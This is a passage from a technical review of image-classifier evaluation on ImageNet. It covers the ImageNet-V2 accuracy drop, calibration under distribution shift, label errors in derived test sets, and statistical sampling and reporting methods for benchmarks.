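The range is 14 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks built after AlexNet. An accuracy of 76% therefore depends as much on how the photographs were chosen as on the network.

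Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. If S is the original test set and D the distribution behind it, and S′ and D′ are their new counterparts, then for the error rates L

$$L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_D)+(L_D-L_{D'})+(L_{D'}-L_{S'})$$

The difference in accuracy between the two collections has three parts: the effect of years of tuning classifiers on the original images, any systematic difference between the collections, and sampling error, which is at most about one percentage point here. Recht and colleagues thought the systematic difference was the main part, although they had tried hard to avoid it.

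### Why the new images were harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argue that the validation images and ImageNet-V2 were less closely matched than the original experiment suggested. Their measured selection frequencies were nearly equal, 0.71 for the validation images and 0.73 for ImageNet-V2, which should have made the two sets equally difficult. But according to the paper, ten votes give only a noisy estimate of how often workers in general would select an image.

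They compare the problem to matching two piles of coins, one rigged to land heads every time and the other fair. If someone flips every coin ten times, a few fair coins will land heads all ten times and look like the rigged ones. Flipping them again would reveal the difference.

The same thing happens with photographs, in a milder form. Suppose that workers select clear photographs 80% of the time and doubtful ones 50% of the time. Suppose also that four fifths of ImageNet's images are clear, because its makers had already filtered them, but only one fifth of the Flickr candidates are. Among images that eight out of ten workers selected, 96% of those from ImageNet would be clear, but only 63% of those from Flickr. A new group of workers would select these ImageNet images 79% of the time on average, and the Flickr images 69% of the time.

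Engstrom and colleagues also give a simple model of the effect. With n workers per image, a share n/(n + α + β) of the new set resembles ImageNet and the rest resembles the unfiltered candidates, where α and β describe how much selection frequencies vary. In their example, α and β both equal 2, so 29% of the set resembles the unfiltered candidates with 10 workers per image, and 9% does with 40.

To check this, Engstrom and colleagues showed both sets to 40 new workers per image. The workers selected the original images 85.2% of the time and the ImageNet-V2 images 80.7%. The new workers were better screened than the old ones, which could have affected the comparison, but the original votes support the same conclusion. When they repeated the matching with five of the original votes instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14.

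They then estimated how large the drop would have been with properly matched images:

| Method | Remaining drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 points |
| Reweight the images by the 40 new votes | 5.7 points |
| Also extrapolate from the effect of leaving out single votes | 4.6 points |
| Fit a statistical model of the true selection frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 points |

By the last estimate, noisy votes explain about 8 of the 11.7 points. The exact share depends on the model, and differences between individual workers, which the model leaves out, might explain some of the rest. The correction changes what the drop means, but the lower scores are still valid. Most ImageNet-V2 images do show the class they are labelled with, and a user whose pictures are slightly harder to recognise than ImageNet's should expect accuracies closer to the lower scores.

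### Repeated use of the validation set

Developers have tuned networks on the same 50,000 images for more than a decade. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that theory predicts measurable overfitting from such long reuse, meaning gains that apply only to those images. Later networks have had more tuning, so they should improve more on the old images than on new ones, and the slope of the line should be below 1.

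Recht and colleagues found a slope of 1.11, the opposite of that pattern. The correction by Engstrom and colleagues lowers the slope to 1.01 ± 0.09, so the evidence is weaker than it first seemed. Even at the low end of that range, ten points of progress on the validation set would correspond to 9.2 points on new images. Tuning may also have raised all the scores by the same amount, which would not affect the slope. If ImageNet-V2 is still slightly harder than the original after the correction, this common gain is at most about 5 points.

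There are several explanations for why reuse did so little harm. Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers mostly react to clear improvements, which limits how much they learn about the test images, and that standard training methods produce a limited range of networks. Mania and colleagues measured high agreement between networks, which supports the second idea. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites a further reason, that a test with many classes is harder to exploit. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) points to a similar result outside ImageNet. In contests on the website Kaggle, rankings on a public test set were a good guide to rankings on a hidden one.

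This reassurance applies to tests with one score. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that a test reporting several criteria can need many more items to stay reliable. If the number of criteria is fixed, the number of items needed grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria also grows logarithmically, the number of items needed can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten. Developers get this richer feedback when they tune for accuracy, calibration error and a trust score together.

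Overfitting to the validation set is therefore probably too small to change the order of networks whose accuracies differ by several points. Leads of half a point are less secure, and according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, no earlier study had isolated the effect of tuning every network in a comparison on the test images. Most of this evidence is also about accuracy, and confidence can behave quite differently on new images.

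### How the order can hold while confidence goes wrong

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why networks keep their order. Each image has a difficulty τ and each network a skill s, and the network is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

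Harder images have a higher μ, which lowers every network's accuracy but never changes how the networks rank. The researchers present the model as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

In the next table, σ = 1 and μ rises from 0 to 0.5. The formula does not constrain confidence, so the table is based on the assumptions that each network starts with an average confidence equal to its accuracy, and that confidence then falls half as far as accuracy does.

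| | Network A (skill 1.0) | Network B (skill 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original images | 76.0% | 80.2% |
| Accuracy on the harder images | 63.8% | 69.0% |
| Mean confidence on the harder images | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overconfidence on the harder images | 6.1 points | 5.6 points |

Network B's lead in accuracy grows slightly, but both networks are now overconfident. Someone who had chosen B for its accuracy would still have the better network, but would make more mistakes than expected if they relied on its probabilities.

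A network computes its confidence from patterns it learned on the training images, and when those patterns become less reliable, its confidence doesn't have to fall as far as its accuracy. Temperature scaling doesn't solve the problem, because a developer chooses the temperature on the original images and then leaves it fixed. An underconfident network, however, becomes better calibrated when its confidence falls less than its accuracy. If network A had started 9 points underconfident, it would end up only 3 points underconfident.

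### Altered and unusual images

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured this lag on distorted photographs. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and tested them on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion increased. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) across the 80 combinations of distortion and strength.

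| Source of the confidence | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted softmax | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.7% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Average of ten separately trained networks | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling still helped, but far less than it does on clean images. Averaging ten networks worked best but took ten times as much computation. Dropout improved calibration, reducing the median ECE by more than half, but its probabilities were less useful overall, with a slightly worse median Brier score than unadjusted softmax (0.754 against 0.733).

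Minderer and colleagues found more encouraging results on distorted photographs and three collections of new images: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R (cartoons, sculptures and other artistic versions of the classes) and ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them). Calibration worsened more slowly in ViT and MLP-Mixer than in the other families. Within most families, larger networks were slightly worse calibrated on clean images but better calibrated on heavily distorted ones. If no other network beat a given network on both accuracy and calibration on ImageNet, the same was generally true on the new collections.

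This result and that of Ovadia and colleagues, who found that good calibration on clean images did not guarantee good calibration on distorted ones, can both hold. Ovadia and colleagues compared ways of obtaining confidence from much the same network, while Minderer and colleagues compared different families of networks. A better-calibrated family can keep its advantage on distorted images even though a correction fitted on clean images loses much of its effect.

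In 2025, Hekler and colleagues tested older network designs and newer ones that started out underconfident. On ImageNet-V2, the ECE of the older designs rose by 0.016 to 0.051, while that of the newer ones fell by 0.022 to 0.037. The newer networks' ECE fell because their accuracy dropped towards their confidence, not because their confidence became a better guide to which answers were wrong.

Correcting the underconfidence beforehand can therefore make calibration worse on other images. Temperature scaling raises the confidence of such a network to match its accuracy on clean images, which removes the underconfidence that would have offset a later drop in accuracy. For EVA, one of the newer designs, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest level of distortion and by 0.034 at the highest. It also made EVA's calibration worse on ImageNet-V2. It improved ConvNeXt's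 calibration on ImageNet-V2 but not on ImageNet-A.

Vision-language models can also be well calibrated on unusual images, at least on average. *M-PFT* (2026) reports that one such model, without further training, had an average ECE of 3.92% across ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches). Tuning the model's text prompts with the paper's method reduced this to 2.03%.

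Results on ImageNet-A need particular care because its makers chose images that ResNet-50 had misclassified. Even a perfectly calibrated network looks overconfident when tested only on its own mistakes, since its accuracy on them is zero and its confidence is above zero. In the Waterloo study, ResNet-50 had a mean confidence of 0.565 when it was wrong, so a test on those answers alone would have shown it to be overconfident by 56.5 points. Networks similar to ResNet-50 share many of its mistakes, so the selection affects their results too. This partly explains the large gap between older and newer networks on ImageNet-A. ImageNet-V2 doesn't have this selection problem.

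### Label faults in the derived sets

These collections use ImageNet's classes and so inherit some of its faults. Volkov and colleagues estimated how many wrong labels the collections contain without relabelling the images. They used the images on which two very different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2, gave the same answer. On ImageNet, the shared answer was wrong 4.74% of the time, judged by the new labels. On ImageNet-V2, it differed from the recorded label for 11.15% of 6,801 images. They attribute the 6.41-point difference to wrong labels, which gives 436 mislabelled images, or 4.4% of all of ImageNet-V2.

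| Test set | Images | Estimated wrong labels, at least | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 436 | 4.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 433 | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 456 | 1.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 2,861 | 5.6% |
| ObjectNet (objects photographed for the test) | 18,574 | 436 | 2.3% |

Volkov and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because the method misses wrong labels on images where the two models disagree. The bounds hold only if the models make the same mistakes as each other as often on the derived sets as on ImageNet. That is doubtful for ImageNet-A, whose makers looked for difficult images. The comparison is also uneven because the new ImageNet labels accept any object in the picture, while the derived sets usually accept only one, so some labels counted as wrong may only be incomplete.

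ImageNet-Hard collects images that a CLIP model could not classify in any of 324 zoomed crops, and about half of them come from the ImageNet validation set. Guo matched that half to people's annotations in ReImageNet and found that 32% of the 5,464 images with a decided annotation had no correct label. A network that never repeats a wrong label can therefore score at most 68% on those 5,464 images. If its average confidence were 80%, it would appear overconfident by at least 12 points, however often it was really right.

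For ImageNet-A, Guo asked one annotator to label 200 images without seeing any model's answers. Of the 140 images the annotator could decide, 10% had a wrong label (95% interval 5% to 16%). This is no higher than the 11.1% for ImageNet as a whole. But the rate for all 200 images could be anywhere from 7% to 37%, depending on how many of the 60 undecided images have wrong labels. The error rate probably differs from ImageNet-Hard's because people checked the ImageNet-A candidates after the network had picked them, and kept clear pictures of single objects.

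Wrong labels may also explain part of the drop on ImageNet-V2. All 66 supervised classifiers in Guo's main analysis misclassify the same 726 of its images, and an independent relabelling found wrong labels on 67% of those, about 4.8% of the whole set. The corresponding share of the original validation set is about 2.2%. The difference would account for two or three points of lost accuracy, though different annotators produced the two figures. This effect probably overlaps with the one Engstrom and colleagues found, because workers are less likely to select an image with a wrong label.

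Correcting the labels changes which answers count as mistakes more than it changes how the models rank. Guo rescored the ImageNet images in ImageNet-Hard, counting an answer as correct only if ReImageNet's annotators had found that class in the image. None of the ten best models moved more than two places in the ranking.

### Use outside the benchmark

Raji and colleagues object to the broader claim that a high score on ImageNet is a step towards general visual ability. They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street picture book. The museum is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world, but its rooms are arbitrary, and the last door, marked "everything else", leads outside.

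Raji and colleagues argue that a score on a dataset measures performance on a finite set of categories and pictures, which particular people chose for particular reasons. To treat the score as a measure of general ability, someone would have to show that the dataset represents all visual tasks, but no list of such tasks exists from which to draw a sample. Collecting more images of the same sort doesn't help, because no one has defined what the images are supposed to represent. Raji and colleagues would prefer tests designed for specific, stated purposes.

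The best reply is in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). It accepts that accuracy on ImageNet is a poor guide to the error rate on other images, but argues that rankings are more robust, because networks that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on other image collections. This is enough to justify using ImageNet to track engineering progress. The results on ImageNet-V2 support the reply, and it is compatible with most of what Raji and colleagues say.

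A ranking isn't enough to support a claim about safe use, because the best of four networks may still be wrong too often. A hospital that wants to act on every answer above 90% confidence has to know how many of those answers will be wrong on its own images. Wong and colleagues had medicine and cars in mind for their trust score, so they need absolute results, which the reply doesn't defend.

Rankings by calibration are also less stable than rankings by accuracy. In the study by Hekler and colleagues, the ViT had an ECE of 0.038 on the validation set and ConvNeXt had an ECE of 0.094. Applying the published ranges of change for older and newer networks gives an ECE on ImageNet-V2 of 0.054 to 0.089 for the ViT and 0.057 to 0.072 for ConvNeXt. These ranges overlap, so the ViT may not be better calibrated than ConvNeXt on ImageNet-V2, even though its photographs were collected in almost the same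 way as the originals.

Even the accuracy ranking changed on medical images. Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the designs on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were consistently more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers, ViT and BEiT. ResNet is the least accurate of the four on ImageNet, so anyone choosing by ImageNet accuracy would have wrongly preferred either transformer to it.

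ImageNet is also less representative of current use because its photographs date from 2012 or earlier. Recht and colleagues mention cars and mobile phones as classes that have changed a good deal since. ImageNet-V2 can't show how much this matters because its makers deliberately used photographs from about the same years, though Hekler and colleagues describe it as "temporally shifted". The images also come from people who chose to share them on Flickr, who tend to leave out the dark, crooked or half-empty pictures that a fixed camera routinely takes.

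The training and validation images also differ from each other, a finding Volkov and colleagues cite from their group's earlier work. One likely cause is that the training images came from several search engines, while nearly all the validation images came from Flickr. A validation score therefore already reflects some change of source. But a developer who uses validation images to adjust a classifier's confidence is fitting it mostly to Flickr images, and the adjustment may not suit images from elsewhere.

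Finally, some networks may have seen the test images in training. CLIP, SigLIP and multimodal language models learn from huge collections of web pages, which can include the original Flickr photos and copies of ImageNet with its labels. Suppose a model has memorised 5% of the test images and is right on 76% of the others. Its measured accuracy is 77.2%. That 1.2-point gain is more than twice the half-point lead that recent papers report for new designs. Few developers publish their training images, so outsiders can rarely check whether they include test images.

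Training on pictures similar to ImageNet's, even without exact copies, can make results on ImageNet look more general than they are. When Hekler and colleagues retrained their networks on skin photographs, the newer designs no longer behaved unusually under distortion, and calibration error again rose with the error rate. The researchers concluded that the robustness on ImageNet came mainly from extensive pretraining on similar data, not from the designs. ImageNet-V2 only partly avoids this problem, because its images also come from Flickr and have been public since 2019.

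## Sampling and reporting methods that reduce the error

Better sampling can reduce the error that comes from using only some of ImageNet's images, though it can't correct wrong labels or make ImageNet resemble other images. The simplest way to reduce this error is to use all 50,000 validation images. They are already labeled, so a sample saves only computation, and for most classifiers it saves little. One graphics card can run ResNet-50 on the whole validation set in a few minutes.

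### When a sample is worth using

Testing on a sample makes sense when each answer is expensive. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues, 2025) tested multimodal language models on ImageNet and other collections. It ran o4-mini on the full benchmark but used smaller subsets for o1 and o3 "due to cost constraints". It also put several images into each classification query to save money, which affected some results. For example, o4-mini was more accurate with fewer images per query. Changing the procedure in this way can change what the test measures, whereas using a random sample widens the margin of error.

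Testing a language model's confidence can take far more computation than testing its accuracy. If researchers compute the probability the model assigns to each of the 1,000 class names, a test on 2,500 images takes about as much computation as generating 2.5 million written answers.

Some tests are slow even for ordinary networks. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) examines the shape of the set of inputs that a network assigns to one class. It reports 1,000 test cases per network, one for each class, with a median time per case of 13 to 35 minutes, depending on the network. At the median time for ResNet-50, 1,000 cases take about 17 days of computing, and 50,000 would take more than two years.

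People are slower still. The relabelling by Beyer and colleagues involved 37,988 labelling tasks, each for five people, or about 190,000 in all.

A researcher may also need only certain classes. *The Hidden Cost of an Image* (2025) used 1,100 validation photographs to judge the quality of pictures made by image generators. When one ImageNet class matched a prompt's subject, the researchers took all 50 of its validation images. When several matched, as with "clock", they drew images at random across those classes so that every subject had equal weight.

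None of these reasons applies to the Waterloo study, which tested four fast networks on images that already had labels. Using all 50,000 images would have narrowed its margins of error and removed any doubt about how the researchers chose which ones to test.

### Stratified sampling

A researcher who does need a sample can often get a more precise result from the same number of images by dividing them into groups, or strata, before drawing:

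1. Group the images by something related to whether the classifier will be right, such as their class or the classifier's confidence.
2. Decide how many images to draw from each group.
3. Draw that number at random within each group and score the answers.
4. Average the scores within each group, then combine the averages, weighting each group by its share of all the images.

If group h has N_h of the N images and its sampled images have an average score of z̄_h, the combined estimate is

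$$\hat\theta=\sum_{h}\frac{N_h}{N}\,\bar z_h$$

Step 2 usually uses proportional allocation, which draws the same fraction of every group. Neyman allocation draws a larger fraction of groups with mixed results, because a few images are enough to measure a group where nearly every answer is right. The table shows both for an imaginary classifier and a sample of 2,500 images.

| Confidence | Images | Accuracy | Drawn, proportional | Drawn, Neyman |
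|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | 25,000 | 95% | 1,250 | 795 |
| medium | 15,000 | 70% | 750 | 1,004 |
| low | 10,000 | 36% | 500 | 701 |

The classifier's overall accuracy is 75.7%. Compared with a plain random sample, proportional allocation reduces the variance of the estimate by 28% and Neyman allocation by 36%. The weights in step 4 are essential with Neyman allocation because it oversamples difficult images by design. Without them, the average of its 2,500 results would be about 68%.

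Grouping images by class reduces the error less. If class accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, differences between classes account for about 5% of the variance, and drawing the same number of images from every class removes only that part.

### How much stratification saves

Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, measured how much such methods reduce the number of labels needed on a range of image collections. They divided the images into ten groups, using either a CLIP model's own confidence or the probability that a larger CLIP model gave to the same answer, and then estimated the first model's accuracy from a small number of labels. They report that the best methods needed about a tenth as many labels as a plain random sample on CIFAR-10 and about a fifth as many on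 Stanford Cars, but no fewer on Dmlab Frames, a set of images from a simulated 3D world.

The detailed results include ImageNet. The table gives each method's squared error as a fraction of the squared error from a plain random sample of the same size, so a method with a value of 0.50 needs half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision.

| Test set | Own confidence, proportional | Larger model, proportional | Own confidence, Neyman | Larger model after calibration, Neyman |
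|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Stanford Cars | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Dmlab Frames | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.01 |
| ImageNet-1k | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.95 | 0.59 | 1.38 | 0.50 |

The best figure for CIFAR-10 here corresponds to needing a fifth as many labels, not a tenth. On ImageNet-1k, grouping images by the model's confidence would reduce the labels needed from 2,500 to about 1,830, and the best method would reduce them to about 1,150. Grouping images by their visual features reduced the number by only 3%.

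The savings depend on how well the predictions separate right answers from wrong ones. On Dmlab Frames, the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so every group had a similar mix of the two and grouping did not help. On Stanford Cars, the model made few mistakes at high confidence, so Neyman allocation could safely move labels from high-confidence images to doubtful ones.

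Neyman allocation can also backfire, because it relies on the predictions to decide which groups are mixed. On another collection, PASCAL VOC 2007, it drew too few images from the most confident group, whose results varied considerably. Fogliato and colleagues therefore recommend proportional allocation by default, and Neyman allocation only when the predictions are well calibrated. They also expect smaller savings on data unlike the model's training data.

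Grouping images by a model's own confidence reduces the number of labels needed, but ImageNet is already labeled, and the model must still run on every image. To reduce queries to an expensive model, a researcher could group the images by the confidence of a cheap public classifier, although the savings would probably be smaller.

Researchers who have already drawn a random sample can use a related method, the difference estimator. It starts from the average confidence on all the images, which requires no labels, and subtracts the overconfidence in the sample. Suppose a network's average confidence is 80.2% on the whole validation set but 80.8% on the sample, where its accuracy is 75.6%. Its overconfidence on the sample is 5.2 points, so its estimated accuracy on the whole set is 80.2% minus 5.2 points, or 75.0%. On ImageNet-1k, the squared error of this method was 0.74 times that of a plain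 average, about the same as for stratified sampling with the model's own confidence.

### Importance sampling for rare classes

Random sampling is especially inefficient for testing a classifier on a single class. Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues point out in *Data-Efficient Model Validation* that if one image in a thousand shows a certain breed of dog, a random sample of 50 images will include no dogs of that breed about 95% of the time.

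Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Shot Validation*, developed a method for this case. They estimate the F1 score, which combines two kinds of mistake. With tp for images of the class that the classifier finds, fp for other images that it wrongly assigns to the class, and fn for images of the class that it misses,

$$F_1=\frac{2\,tp}{2\,tp+fp+fn}$$

Nearly all ImageNet images neither belong to the class nor receive its label, so they don't enter the formula. Importance sampling draws the informative images more often, then weights each image to correct for its changed chance of selection. An image that was ten times as likely to be drawn as in a plain random sample counts a tenth as much.

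The best probability of drawing each image depends on how likely that image is to show the class. A well-calibrated classifier would estimate this likelihood, but calibrating one requires labels, which the method is meant to reduce the need for. Poms and colleagues therefore alternate between labeling and calibration. They start with ten labels, use them to recalibrate the classifier's scores, recalculate the drawing probabilities, and then collect a new batch of labels twice as large. The final estimate averages the results of several rounds.

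The method was tested on three networks trained with 1% of ImageNet's training labels, with each of the 1,000 classes treated as a separate yes-or-no task. With fewer than 300 labels per class, it had consistently lower error on the validation set than the competing methods. With about 500, most methods did equally well because they had found nearly all the relevant images. The method also estimates its own variance from a single run, so a researcher can stop labelling when the result is precise enough.

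A sample chosen for one network can give a less accurate estimate for another. The method is more likely to draw images that the first network assigns to the class or scores highly. A second network may make its mistakes on images that the method rarely draws. When one of these is drawn, its large weight can shift the whole estimate. In the experiments, using a sample chosen for another network at most doubled the squared error, and the estimate was often still competitive with those from other methods. Poms and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the three networks had similar training. A random or class-balanced sample is safer for comparing very different classifiers because it favours none of them.

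Even the whole validation set leaves considerable uncertainty about a classifier's performance on a single class. Poms and colleagues estimate that the F1 score of a typical class has a standard deviation of about 0.055 when measured on a random set of 50,000 images.

### How many images a comparison needs

Before running an expensive test, a researcher can calculate how many images it needs. Miller gives a formula that, for classifiers that always give the same answer to the same image, reduces to

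$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\sigma_d^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the smallest gap worth detecting, and σ_d is the standard deviation of the image-by-image difference between the two classifiers. The value of z_{α/2} is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The value of z_β sets the chance of detecting the gap and is 0.84 for an 80% chance.

MobileNet-V1 and ShuffleNet-V2 were 0.010 apart in NetTrustScore. Suppose the paired difference has a standard deviation of 0.25, which is plausible for these networks. A margin equal to the gap then requires

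$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times 0.25^2}{0.010^2}\approx 2{,}400$$

This sample size is too small to detect the gap reliably. If the true gap is 0.010, about half of all samples will show a smaller one, which falls within the margin of error. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 4,900 images, calculated by replacing 1.96 with 2.80. With 2,500 images, the smallest gap a study has an 80% chance of detecting is 0.014.

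The table shows the formula's results for other comparisons. For accuracy, the variance depends mainly on d, the share of images that exactly one of the two networks gets right.

| Gap to detect | Assumption | Images for a margin equal to the gap | Images for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.016 in NetTrustScore | standard deviation 0.25 | 940 | 1,900 |
| 0.010 in NetTrustScore | standard deviation 0.25 | 2,400 | 4,900 |
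| 1.6 points of accuracy | d = 15% | 2,200 | 4,600 |
| 0.5 points of accuracy | d = 10% | 15,400 | 31,400 |
| 0.5 points of accuracy | d = 15% | 23,000 | 47,100 |

Detecting a half-point lead in accuracy can require almost the whole validation set, so a sample of a few thousand images is of little use for this.

The standard deviation has to be estimated from earlier results or a trial run on a few hundred images. If the estimate is 0.25 but the true value is 0.30, the required sample grows from 4,900 images to about 7,100. The formula also assumes that images are drawn independently, so a sample of complete classes needs more images.

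Language models can give different answers when asked about the same image more than once, which adds variance. Asking each question several times reduces this variance, but not the variance that comes from the choice of images. If every query costs the same, querying new images reduces the total variance more than repeating old ones.

### Checking a ranking on random subsets

Anyone who has run the classifiers on the whole validation set can find out directly how reliable a sample of 2,500 would have been:

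1. For every image, save each network's answer and confidence.
2. Draw 2,500 of the 50,000 images at random, without repeats.
3. Recompute every network's score on those images and record the ranking.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 1,000 rankings, and count how often they differ from the ranking on all 50,000.

The networks run only once, so scoring the 1,000 subsets takes seconds. If two networks' NetTrustScores differ by 0.010 on the whole set, and both have a standard deviation of 0.25, their order should reverse in about 20 of the subsets. It should reverse in about 150 if the gap is 0.005, and in about 340 if it is 0.002.

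With twenty reversals, a single subset would still have only about an even chance of showing a gap larger than its own margin of error. The check also applies only to the validation set, since all the subsets come from it.

Drawing 50 complete classes in step 2, instead of 2,500 separate images, shows how much the result depends on the choice of classes. Suppose ShuffleNet-V2 leads MobileNet-V1 by 1.6 points of accuracy on the whole set, with d at 15%, and its lead varies across classes with a standard deviation of 8 points. The order would reverse in about 17 of 1,000 random subsets of images but in about 70 of 1,000 sets of complete classes. The same procedure can measure the bias of the expected calibration error (ECE). If the ECE averages 3.0% over the subsets of images but is 2.0% on all 50,000, a sample of 2,500 overstates it by about one point on average.

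### The bootstrap

A researcher who has results for only one subset can use the bootstrap, which treats the subset as a stand-in for all the images. A program draws 2,500 images with replacement from the subset's 2,500, so some appear more than once and about 37% don't appear at all. It then recomputes the score and repeats the process thousands of times. The range covered by the middle 95% of the scores is the 95% confidence interval.

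To compare two networks, the program must draw images and keep both networks' results for each image paired. If the subset consists of complete classes, the program should draw whole classes instead of individual images.

André and colleagues compared several ways to turn the resampled scores into an interval on medical images. They found that the percentile method, the one described here, was the most robust. The basic bootstrap, which reflects the percentiles around the original estimate, was almost always the least reliable. They consider 9,999 repetitions a good default, which usually takes seconds.

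They also found that scores averaged across classes need more data. Intervals for ordinary accuracy were nearly as reliable as intended with about 50 cases, but balanced accuracy, the average of the class accuracies, needed about three times as many. A NetTrustScore that weights every class equally is also an average across classes, and a random sample of 2,500 images leaves some classes with none.

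Miller regards the bootstrap as unnecessary for a plain average because the standard-error formula works just as well. The bootstrap is more useful for measures without a simple formula, such as the AUROC, but it can mislead for the ECE because resampling adds random variation to that already in the sample. For a perfectly calibrated network tested on 2,500 images, this raises the average apparent ECE from about 2.2% to about 3.1%. The resulting interval would be centred on 3.1% although the true error is zero, so researchers should start from a debiased estimate.

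### What to report

The most useful thing to publish is the list of sampled images. Every validation image has a fixed file name, and 2,500 names fit in a small text file. With the list, other researchers can test their own networks on the same images, see which classes are included and look up corrected labels. If each network's answer and confidence for every image are also published, readers can calculate any score in this field, including paired margins. Publishing only the random seed is less reliable because different software can draw different images from the same seed.

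A report should also state which part of ImageNet the images come from and how the authors sampled them. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) proposes a standard card for describing tests, and its card for ImageNet lists both the validation set and the hidden test set, so the name "ImageNet" alone doesn't identify which set was used. The sampling method helps determine the margin of error, which is wider when authors sample whole classes than when they sample images individually.

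A comparison of two networks needs a confidence interval for the difference between their scores, computed from the paired results, because readers can't work it out from two separate margins of error. Miller suggests reporting the number of questions, the difference, its standard error, its confidence interval and the correlation between the two sets of scores. Under a conference checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), authors should explain what their error bars cover. An interval for the choice of images, for example, doesn't include the variation from retraining the same network. Authors should also state whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. With 2,500 images, the standard deviation is 50 times the standard error.

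Authors should name the labels they used and the version, since some sets, such as ReImageNet, are still being revised. Scoring rules also affect the results, so authors should say whether an answer could match any object in the picture and how they treated images with no valid class.

Finally, authors should report results on both the original and the corrected labels. Results on the original labels can be compared with more than a decade of earlier work, and adding the corrected labels shows how much of a network's score comes from repeating label errors. Both scores can be calculated from the same saved answers, so the second takes almost no extra work. If two networks rank in a different order on the corrected labels, their order on the original labels is weak evidence about which one recognises objects better.
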